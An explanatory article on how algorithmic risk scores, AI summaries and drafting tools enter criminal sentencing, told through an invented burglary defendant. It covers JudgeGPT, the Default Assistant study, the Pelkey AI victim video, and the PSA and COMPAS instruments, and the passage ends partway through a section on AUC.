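# Algorithmic tools in sentencing: does the judge still decide, and which automated stages matter most?

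## How a sentence is decided and where software enters

In sentencing, a judge usually sets the punishment for a person who has pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, within limits set by the legislature. Algorithmic sentencing tools are statistical procedures and computer programs that help with this work. The best known are risk assessment instruments, which use a fixed procedure, usually a points table or a statistical model, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The resulting number or category is called a risk score. Some tools also suggest a punishment based on the score. Courts have recently begun to try language models that summarise case files and draft text.

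Correctional staff in the United States have scored offenders in some form since the early 1900s (Song 2026, *On Probation*). In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments now in use still rest on conventional statistics. They could identify only one real-world example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

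By law, the judge decides the sentence, but software can do much of the work that leads up to that decision and some of the work that follows it.

### One burglary, from plea to appeal

Pike, an invented defendant aged 24, broke into a closed hardware shop at night, took tools worth 1,900 dollars and pleaded guilty to burglary in a court of an invented American state. The state uses a risk assessment instrument and has sentencing guidelines, which set a range of punishments based on the gravity of the offence and the defendant's record.

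Before the judge sees Pike again, a probation officer investigates him and writes a presentence report, the account of offender and offence that a court receives before sentencing. Federal courts routinely get one, while state courts typically require one only for felonies, according to Song. The officer collects versions of the crime from the victim, witnesses and police, and interviews Pike about his family, schooling, work, drug use, mental health and record. The interview is risky for the defence because the officer may take Pike's answers out of context, but declining it may make him look as if he has something to hide.

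Software can be used from this point on. A program may pull the criminal record from a database, condense the police file or write part of the report. California's Placer County, whose probation officers handle more than 50 reports a week, is working with the vendor Tyler Technologies on automated reports for the court. McMaken (2026) writes in *Inside Placer County's Decision to Shape AI-Driven Probation*, published on the vendor's own site, that the effort is still under way and that officers will keep final authority over what the reports contain. Suppose a program condenses Pike's record and wrongly lists a 2021 burglary charge that a court dismissed as a conviction. It also leaves out a letter from his employer.

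The officer then enters Pike's details into the risk assessment instrument, which assigns points for age, employment and previous convictions. Pike scores 8. In this state, high risk starts at 8, and that category carries a recommendation of prison instead of probation. Without the false conviction, he would have scored 6.

The next step is to calculate the guideline range. In federal cases the probation officer does this, and may raise the range after concluding that the defendant obstructed justice or has not properly accepted responsibility. A program can do the arithmetic, but a person still has to reach the conclusions behind it. Pike's range is 12 to 24 months in prison, and would be the same without the 2021 entry. The officer recommends 18 months, but the judge may go below the range and impose probation.

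Both sides now receive the report. Under one federal court's local rule, which sets a typical timetable, the officer must hand over the report at least 35 days before the hearing, and the parties have 14 days to send written objections (U.S. Courts, *Rule 32*). Meanwhile, the judge may also use software to prepare. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds court filings into an AI tool that produces a timeline of the case and of the parties' claims. He told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that law clerks would otherwise spend between half an hour and an hour on the timeline.

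At the hearing, Pike's lawyer has to start from the 18 months the officer recommended. Song argues that this is a large part of a probation officer's power, because the prosecution and defence argue for or against the recommendation whether or not the court adopts it. The judge listens, imposes 18 months, and gives reasons that mention the break-in, the record and a "high risk of reoffending". A program may have drafted those reasons. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts survey in which every participating judge used generative AI, some of them to summarise long filings or to draft written work. The centre had selected early adopters, so the survey cannot show how common the practice is.

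Pike may appeal, and a higher court will then review the record and the reasons. The presentence report stays in use after the appeal. Prisons use it to classify inmates, and it comes up again if the police rearrest the same person. Software may take over some of the writing at this stage too. Canada's prison service has tested AI for drafting the profile that staff compile when an inmate arrives, though *Canada testing AI to profile federal inmates, raising bias and rights concerns* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the service had not used the system operationally. Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that such a system could carry outdated or wrong records into parole and classification decisions. An error like the one in Pike's record could keep causing harm in those decisions long after the sentence was settled.

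### Four stages and the level of automation

Software may do nearly all of one task in Pike's court and none of the next, so asking whether the court "uses AI" is too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from engineering psychology, allows a finer question by dividing the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Within one system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

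Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, carried the model over to judging, for a survey of which uses of software people regard as fair. They reduced an earlier eight-point scale of automation to five points, from "manual" to "full". Applied to Pike, the four stages look like this:

| Stage | In Pike's case | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Police file, criminal record, interview | The officer searches a database and copies out the entries | A program selects, merges and summarises the files |
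| Analysing it | Risk score, guideline range | The officer adds up points on a form | A model computes the score straight from linked records |
| Selecting a decision | Prison or probation, and for how long | The judge sees a list of the lawful options | A program proposes one sentence for the judge to accept or reject |
| Carrying it out | Court order, written reasons, transfer to prison | A clerk fills in a template | A program writes the reasons and issues the order |

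The stages overlap, as Barysė and Sarel acknowledge, because a judge must find and analyse an argument before selecting it as the most relevant. The program that condensed Pike's file was nominally only gathering information, but leaving out the employer's letter amounts to a judgment that a steady job matters little to the sentence, and the law expects the judge to decide what is relevant. The cut-off also involves more than one stage. An instrument's output is an estimate, but where "high risk" begins is, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a normative matter and not an empirical one. Somebody set the cut-off at 8, and if they had set it at 9, the same estimate would have reached the judge without a recommendation of prison. Even writing reasons, which looks like mere execution, can change the choice, since a judge who cannot find words to justify 18 months may reconsider.

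Parasuraman and colleagues meant their four-stage model as a guide to design, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A judge given a ready-made timeline, for example, has the new task of checking it. Later researchers have doubted whether models of this type predict such changes well. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human interaction with automation, accept that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are therefore more useful for identifying where software enters a case than for predicting how a judge will respond to it.

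### What it can mean for the judge to keep the final decision

People who introduce these tools tend to promise that a human will make the final decision. In England, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended AI for jobs such as summarising case files but wanted it "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making" (Legal Cheek, *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, 2026). Pike's case shows three things this promise could mean.

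It could mean *formal authority*, the judge's legal power to impose a sentence other than the one the tool suggests. Pike's judge plainly has this power, since she could have overridden the recommendation and given him probation.

It could also mean that the tool has little *influence*. A tool's influence is the difference between the sentence imposed with it and the sentence the judge would have imposed without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write $D_{H+M}$ for the decision of a human advised by a machine and $D_H$ for the decision of a human alone. If, without the score, Pike's judge would have chosen probation with drug treatment, then the tool's influence on his case is 18 months in prison.

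In a real case nobody sees both decisions, so researchers have to estimate the gap by comparing groups of cases. According to the same review, results so far suggest at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and high rates of override. This gives some reassurance that judges don't simply defer to a score. But a small average effect could still include a large effect on people who, like Pike, are exactly at a cut-off. The review also covers predictive risk assessment but not software that finds, summarises or drafts documents, so its findings don't apply to the program that garbled his record.

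Influencing a sentence is not a fault in itself, since a tool that never changed one would be a waste of money. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* finds this problem in *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court defended the use of a score partly by saying that the sentence would have been the same without it.

A third reading concerns *contestable reasons*, meaning grounds for the sentence that the judge can explain and the defendant can examine and dispute. Pike's judge does badly on this reading. She wrote "high risk of reoffending" because the report gave that category. If neither she nor his lawyer saw how many points each answer contributed, nobody in the courtroom can see that the dismissed 2021 charge is counted in the 8. His lawyer can argue that Pike is not dangerous, but cannot examine or dispute the grounds for the report's conclusion.

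So this judge has full formal authority, but the tool moved her sentence from probation to prison, and Pike cannot test the reason she gave. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could explain this. But she may also have read every page in front of her carefully, because the employer's letter was not among them. The power to override the tool does little to correct an omission the judge doesn't know about.

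How much a tool influences a sentence is also separate from whether the judge's reasons can be challenged. If the defence had received the full score sheet, spotted the false conviction and had the score corrected to 6, the recommendation would have changed to probation. Suppose a judge who had been leaning towards prison then followed it and explained which facts persuaded her. The tool would have greatly influenced the sentence, but her reasons would still be open to challenge. If she had instead ignored every tool and written two lines of boilerplate, the tools would have had no influence, yet her reasons would be hard to challenge.

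### What due process asks of a sentence

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty or property, but it applies more loosely to sentencing than to a trial. For example, presentence reports often repeat the police account of a crime, even though, as Song notes, courts typically do not admit police reports wholesale as evidence.

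Due process requires a sentence to be based on accurate information. The classic authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). Townsend, who had no lawyer, had pleaded guilty in Pennsylvania to two burglaries and two robberies. The trial judge read out a list of earlier charges, joked about a stolen saxophone, and sentenced him to 10 to 20 years. But a magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge, and courts had found Townsend not guilty on two of the others. The Supreme Court reversed because the sentence rested on assumptions about his record that were "materially untrue", and it did not matter whether the errors were careless or deliberate.

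The ruling is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court added that the severity of a sentence within the legal limits was no ground for relief, that a mere mistake of fact would not necessarily violate due process, and that the hearing was unfair partly because Townsend had no lawyer to correct the falsehoods. Pike has a lawyer and only one false entry, so he would not clearly get relief under *Townsend*. Townsend's judge also recited the false charges aloud, so the transcript preserved them for the appeal. A false conviction counted in a total of 8 leaves no such record unless someone keeps and discloses the calculation.

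In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated a death sentence imposed by a judge who had relied on a presentence report with a confidential section that the defence had not seen. The jury had found that the mitigating circumstances outweighed the aggravating ones and advised a life sentence for Gardner, who had killed his wife. Florida argued that sources would talk only in confidence, that disclosure would cause delay and disrupt rehabilitation, and that judges could be trusted with secret information. Justice Stevens answered that confidences may be no better than gossip, and that debate between adversaries is often essential to finding the truth. Gardner had had no opportunity "to deny or explain" the information the judge relied on. Stevens also required the full report to be in the record on appeal.

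*Gardner* was a death penalty case, and Stevens wrote for only three justices. In ordinary federal cases, a procedural rule provides the same protection. OpenJurist's text of *18 USC Appendix Rule 32* requires the court to verify that the defendant and the defence lawyer have read and discussed the presentence report, summarise any withheld information it will rely on, and let the lawyers comment.

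Other demands have more varied legal sources. The Constitution requires judges throughout the United States to be impartial. It requires attention to the individual offender chiefly in capital cases, and elsewhere that attention depends mostly on statutes and sentencing practice. Federal law requires the judge to state reasons in open court and gives the defendant a right of appeal, while the states have their own rules. In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects similar interests through the right to a fair trial. It guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and the European Court of Human Rights has derived from it a duty to give reasons and a right to comment on the material before the court.

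### Sentencing and pretrial release

Much of the best evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from a decision made before sentencing, called pretrial release, about whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. The accused has not been convicted, so punishment is not supposed to be a factor. The decision depends mainly on a forecast of whether the person will come back to court and whether the police will arrest them again in the meantime.

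The forecast is one consideration among several at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate prediction from decision in their notation. An instrument predicts an outcome $Y$, such as rearrest, from recorded facts $X$, such as age and criminal history. The judge also predicts the outcome, using the same facts and things the data do not capture, such as remorse, with some noise from fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The judge then makes the decision $D$, and may weigh deterrence and retribution as well as either prediction. Even a flawless forecast that Pike will steal again would not settle whether he deserves 18 months for taking 1,900 dollars' worth of tools.

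This affects how well findings about pretrial release apply to sentencing. A judge who releases someone the instrument rates as high risk often disagrees with the forecast, and what the person does next can give some evidence of whether the judge was right. Detaining someone rated as low risk gives no such evidence, because a person in jail has no chance to skip court or offend while on release. At sentencing, a judge who sends a low-risk burglar to prison may agree entirely with the forecast but think the crime too serious for probation, so it would be wrong to count that override as a prediction error. Release studies can still show whether judges notice a score and whether their decisions change when they see one. They are much weaker evidence of how much a score will change sentences, or whether it will improve them.

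## Gathering and summarising the case information

A risk score, a guideline range and the judge's own view of an offender all start from the case file, so an error in the file affects everything that follows. In Pike's case, the false conviction and the missing letter both had this effect.

### From database search to written summary

The simplest tool is a database search. A clerk types in Pike's name and date of birth, and the program returns every record that matches both. Errors usually have causes that are easy to understand, such as a misspelt name or a record that nobody updated after the court dismissed the charge.

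A long file or a library of past rulings also needs ranking, because a search for a common word returns more than anyone can read. Many programs rank with a formula called BM25, which gives a passage $d$ a score for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{t,d}+k\,(1-b+b\,L_d/\bar L)}$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears in the passage, $L_d/\bar L$ is the passage's length divided by the average length, and $\text{idf}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constants $k$ and $b$ are settings. With $k$ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, the formula multiplies a word's weight by 1 if it appears once, by about 1.7 if it appears three times and by about 2.2 if it appears ten times. A word that never appears adds nothing, so if a program searches Pike's file for "employment", a letter saying that he "has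 stocked my shelves for three years" scores zero.

Other programs avoid this problem with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "employment" can then find the letter about the shelves, though it is harder to explain why one passage ranked above another.

A language model can turn the results into prose. On its own, it has no information about Pike's file and may cite precedents that don't exist. Developers therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the user's question. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a system of this kind that they built for Pakistan's trial courts on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Its collection holds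 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, cut into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a judge asks a question, the program chooses search terms, ranks the passages with BM25 and gives the model the top ten. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages it cites.

A system that retrieves and summarises case information can lose a fact at three points. The collection may not contain the fact, the search may rank the relevant passage too low to reach the model, or the model may receive the passage but leave the fact out of its summary.

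### Why an omission is harder to notice than a false statement

Suppose a program summarises Pike's file in two sentences: "Pike, 24, took tools worth 1,900 dollars from a closed hardware shop at night. He has a burglary conviction from 2021." The second sentence is false, but a reader can check it. Pike can object that the court dismissed the charge, and a clerk can look up the case.

The file also contains the letter from his employer, who wrote that Pike had worked for him for three years and could keep his job if he stayed out of prison. This is a mitigating fact, one that favours a lighter sentence. Leaving it out doesn't make either sentence of the summary wrong, and there is no sign in the summary that the letter exists. The judge would have to read the whole file to find it, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. General suspicion of summaries doesn't help much either,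 because a judge who suspects an omission still can't tell whether the missing information would help Pike or hurt him.

Pike and his lawyer are in the best position to notice a gap, since they know what they sent in. They can point one out in the presentence report, but not in a timeline that a judge generates in chambers and doesn't share.

A different design keeps the whole text and highlights the parts that seem important. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues tested AI summaries and AI highlighting of legal complaints on 206 law students. Highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured drop in quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Someone who reads only the highlights may still miss the employer's letter, but it remains in the text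 for them to find.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT for

Mehmood and colleagues tested JudgeGPT on working judges, in a randomised trial run with Pakistan's judiciary. The courts there are short of staff, with fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, and the average participant decided 115 cases a month. The trial took in 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges, and assigned them at random to three arms:

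| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

The arms are unequal in size because the judicial academy that ran the courses wanted more judges to get the tool and the targeted training. That training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting and checked the answers against the sources. In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control arm called themselves frequent users of generative AI, so direct comparisons between the arms test JudgeGPT against whatever other AI tools judges had found for themselves.

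The main result comes from comparing districts rather than the three arms, because Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, and the latest figures available to the researchers ended in December 2024. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had received the tool and the targeted course in March 2024, then tested whether resolved cases had risen more, relative to the district's earlier years, where that share was larger. At median exposure, where about 20% of a district's judges had the tool and the course, the estimate is 1,848 additional resolved cases a year, a rise of 6.3% over the average district. The generic course began only in 2025, after the period counted, so the 6.3% reflects the tool and the training together, and these figures don't show what effect the accounts would have had without training.

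Because faster work could mean worse decisions, Mehmood and colleagues also counted appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. They found about 0.15 fewer for a 20-point rise in exposure. That decline is less than 1% of the usual rate and is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes at once, so it is safer to conclude only that appeals did not noticeably rise.

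The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the courses. Opinions from judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but they were no less readable and had no fewer legal arguments. The researchers used a GPT model to compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge. The model rated the later one higher in about 59% of pairs in the targeted arm and 42% in the control arm. Two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's (73.0%).

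These measures can reasonably show whether quality collapsed, but they are weak evidence of whether decisions were correct. People appeal when they have lost, can afford it and think they may win. A poor defendant who accepts a wrong ruling isn't counted, and a better-written ruling might discourage an appeal without being any more correct. The study also counted only appeals within the trial courts, because reversals by the High Courts may take years to appear in the data. The text comparison checked opinions against each other, not against their case files. If a judge overlooked a letter like the one from Pike's employer, the opinion could still be clear, well reasoned and better than last year's.

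The chat logs show more directly what the judges handed over. Nearly 60% of prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge asked for something closer to the decision itself, such as an assessment of the right outcome, the reasoning for it, or an order written without much input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but a fifth is a large share for a tool that judges used mainly for research and writing support. A judge can also move from gathering information to selecting a decision within the same chat.

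Targeted training led judges to use a larger share of their prompts for improving and summarising text, and a smaller share for open questions, than judges who had only the generic course. They also wrote about eight times as many prompts, so they may still have asked more open questions in total. The targeted course presented improving and summarising text as valuable, low-risk uses because a judge who supplies the text can compare the result with it. It warned against open questions that are not tied to a particular law or precedent, since the model is more likely to invent an answer and the answer is harder to check. Summarising carries less risk of invented law than open questions do, but it is the task most exposed to omissions, which neither appeal rates nor writing scores would detect.

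The trial had little to do with sentencing. The judges heard both civil and criminal cases, and the researchers measured resolved cases, appeals and writing, but not punishments. JudgeGPT also searched past rulings and statutes for judges, whereas the errors in Pike's case arose when a program summarised facts about him.

### Checking a recommendation against the file

Worledge and colleagues built a tool that works on the facts in case files for default judgments, which a court can give to a plaintiff when the person sued does not respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond, so usually nobody on the other side points out errors. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

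To see how well this worked, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. Trained law students marked every requirement in each case three times, and the majority answer counted. Of these cases, 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. Busy people also overlook things, so an assistant that makes some mistakes could still improve on the courts' current review.

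A tool called the Default Assistant divides each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, it uses embeddings to retrieve four or ten pages of the file. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then searches the original documents for each one, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with text copied directly from the file. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages.

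The order of these steps matters because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. With the Default Assistant, the user can open the cited page, see the highlighted passage, and compare its date with the one in the explanation. This takes a few seconds, whereas finding the date unaided means searching the file.

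Sixty-six law students tested the tool after 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and was randomly assigned to work with or without the tool's recommendations. Students with the recommendations were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% (about 13 seconds) faster. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still in time. Accuracy barely changed on whether the amount requested matched the complaint, which a student could check by looking in one or two known places.

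The assistant helped students overall but also led to some errors. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when a student accepted the assistant's wrong recommendation and a student without the assistant had judged the same requirement correctly. They found only a few such cases per requirement, but these occurred across the requirements. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. A court that reviews thousands of files would benefit overall, but a defendant in one of the over-reliance cases could be worse off, because a reviewer without the tool might have judged the case correctly.

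Citations also let the user confirm that a quoted passage is in the file, but not that the rest of the file agrees with it. If the assistant quotes a payment date from page 2 and misses a conflicting date on page 40, the link still works and gives the user no reason to check page 40. The experiment had too few defective cases to measure this well. On the requirement about the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 63% of the defects and those without it caught 68%, a difference of one case.

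Unlike court staff, the students in the experiment were new to the work, had more than twice the usual time and worked from an explicit checklist, which may by itself have improved their reviews. Even students without the assistant were stricter than the court, which had rejected none of 92 sampled requests on the grounds audited, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. Overworked staff might therefore benefit more from the assistant than the students did, or they might have less time to open the citations.

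This study did not involve sentencing. The most important difference is that the law lists what a creditor must prove, so the assistant can report a missing item, but there is no complete list of mitigating facts. A court could require a program to look for evidence about work, family, health and addiction, and a blank next to "work" might have led someone to the employer's letter. But a checklist would still miss any mitigating fact that its designers hadn't thought of.

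### AI in presentence reports

In a presentence report, the criminal record is a list, while the interview, the family history and the letters are open-ended. Software could link each entry in the criminal record to the court document behind it. An officer who followed the link for Pike's 2021 entry would see that the court had dismissed the charge.

Placer County's automated reports are still in development, so the evidence on such reports is indirect, and it is mixed. An officer who has interviewed Pike is better prepared than the Los Angeles students to notice a gap, because he has heard about the job from Pike himself. But if the software saves time and the office then gives each officer more cases, he may start to read the draft instead of the file. The Pakistani results give a reason to train officers in which parts of a draft need checking, not just give them the program.

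The defence can object to the report, but *Townsend v. Burke* gives it a stronger basis for challenging a false statement than for challenging an omission, and the missing letter does not make anything in the report false. Pike's lawyer can give the letter to the judge at the hearing if someone has noticed that it is missing.

### The AI video at the Pelkey sentencing

Victims' families, as well as courts and probation offices, can put software-made material into a sentencing file. On 1 May 2025, Judge Todd Lang in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas, whom a jury had found guilty of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Martinson (2025) reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that nearly 50 people had submitted written victim impact statements, which describe the victim and the harm the crime did, and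 that ten people spoke. The family also played an AI-generated video in which Pelkey appeared to address the court.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. The family used AI to recreate his face and voice from pictures and recordings, and the figure on screen first explained that it was an AI version of him. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and it spoke of forgiveness. The software changed how the judge received Wales's idea of what her brother would have said, but it did not find or summarise any information about him.

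Lang said he loved the video and that it felt genuine, and he spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He then imposed 10.5 years, more than the nine the prosecution had asked for. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* describes this as the presumptive, or standard, term for the offence, although some other reports called it the maximum.

The defence had little chance to prepare a response. Wales told her own lawyer about the video only the night before the hearing, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*. Prosecutors later said they had not known what the family would present, and the family's lawyers argued that Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance, as CBS News reported in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Horcasitas's lawyer did not object at the hearing.

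A week later, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025) argued for allowing such AI statements, within reasonable limits set by the trial judge. Relatives already speak on behalf of a dead victim, and courts have long accepted photographs and video montages of the person's life. On this view, an AI statement extends an accepted practice, and the risk of bias is smaller than at trial because the defendant's guilt is no longer in question.

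The appeal took well over a year. The Arizona Court of Appeals' docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) shows that the court paused the case from August to early November 2025 so that the trial court and the parties could settle what the record contained. On 30 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Because the defence had not objected to the video, the judges reviewed it only for fundamental error, a demanding test. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that they accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey but found the synthetic part too unreliable because it presented statements his sister had imagined as his own.

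The label did not prevent this, because Judge Lang still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own despite being told that software had made the images and the voice. The court compared the video with photographs in an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*, which showed a dead police officer's children at his grave. According to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), those photographs had come close to prejudicing the judge but, unlike the video, recorded a real event.

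It is unclear how much the video changed the sentence. Lang imposed a sentence 18 months longer than prosecutors had requested, although one would expect a message of forgiveness to shorten it. Prosecutors argued that he had not considered the video when setting the sentence, and the family's lawyers pointed out that he had already heard a lot about Pelkey from other people. The appeals court accepted that it could not determine the video's precise effect, but found it enough that the judge had relied on the video and that this had made the hearing fundamentally unfair.

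As in *Townsend*, the appeal could draw on what the judge had said aloud. If a program had dropped one of the nearly 50 written statements from a summary made only for the judge, the appeal would have had nothing comparable to draw on.

KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported on 30 October that prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court. If the ruling stands, Lang will sentence Horcasitas again. Wales, who wrote the script, told Gault that she is prepared to read it aloud to the judge herself.

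## Calculating a risk score

Pike's score of 8 depended on his file and on a table of points drawn up earlier from other people's records. Whoever builds such a table has to choose an outcome to predict and the facts to predict it from, work out how many points each fact gets, and set the cutoffs between categories.

### From past cases to a points table

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because its makers publish all of its point values. Courts use it for pretrial release, not sentencing, but many sentencing instruments add up points in much the same way.

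Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, created the PSA in 2013. It predicts whether a released person will miss a court hearing, whether they will be arrested again, and whether that arrest will be for a violent offence. To find out which facts go with these outcomes, the researchers needed past cases with known outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that helps courts use the PSA, reports that they gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest either the data had gaps or the person had stayed in jail.

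The points are therefore based on people whom judges had released. Judges may have kept others in jail for reasons that no database records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, the released people were probably safer than jailed people with the same criminal history, and the table will understate the risk of people like those kept in jail.

A statistical model then measures how strongly each fact goes with the outcome. The usual one is logistic regression:

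$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. Each $x$ is a fact about the person, such as 1 for a pending charge and 0 for none, and a computer finds the weights $b$ that fit the old cases best. A weight of 0.69 for a pending charge would double the odds, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. A person with a 25% risk (odds of 1 to 3) would move to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). The PSA's designers appear to have estimated its weights with a model of this kind and rounded them to whole numbers, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

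Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives these points for a new arrest:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at the current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
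| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second table converts it to a scale from 1 to 6. One or two points become a 2 on the scale, three or four become a 3, and five or six become a 4.

Suppose the jail had scored Pike this way after his arrest, and that he had an old shoplifting conviction and had missed one hearing last year. That makes two points, which gives him a score of 2. The false burglary conviction adds a third point and raises his score to 3. If the false entry also included a jail term, he would have five points and a score of 4. If Pike had been 22 instead of 24, his age would have added twice as many points as a felony conviction.

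Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires staff to add up the points with software, not by hand. This prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't correct false entries in the record. Every report must also show the person's result on each of the nine factors as well as the three scores, which makes false entries easier to spot. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each local court system decides what follows from a score by writing its own matrix that matches scores to conditions of release.

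Most instruments in use are about as simple as this one. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), among the most widely used in sentencing and probation, came out of clinical psychology and criminology in the 1990s. Its designers chose the form of the calculation based on theory and earlier research. With modern machine learning, a computer would search for the form instead, but studies disagree on whether this predicts crime any better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because machine learning methods gain most from rich data such as images or text, whereas a risk assessment instrument uses a handful of facts like age and criminal history.

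### The undisclosed formula of COMPAS

Outsiders can check much less of COMPAS, a commercial instrument that courts have used for both pretrial release and sentencing. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that the company said its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. This secrecy was also at issue in *Loomis*. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels them low up to 4, medium from 5 to 7 and high from 8.

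The COMPAS formula is secret, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, as in the PSA. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, two law professors, reverse-engineered its score for violent reoffending and attributed roughly 60% of it to age, a result discussed in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"*. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, since a young offender may be less to blame. A judge who sees only "high risk" cannot tell that the defendant's youth contributed heavily to the label, and may count against him a fact she would otherwise have counted in his favour.

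### AUC and calibration

A judge who reads that Pike scored 8 might want to know whether people who score 8 reoffend more often than people who score 4, and also how often people who score 8 reoffend. An instrument can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The usual measure of how well a tool ranks people is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. With an AUC of 0.70, the reoffender has the higher score in seven out of ten such pairs.

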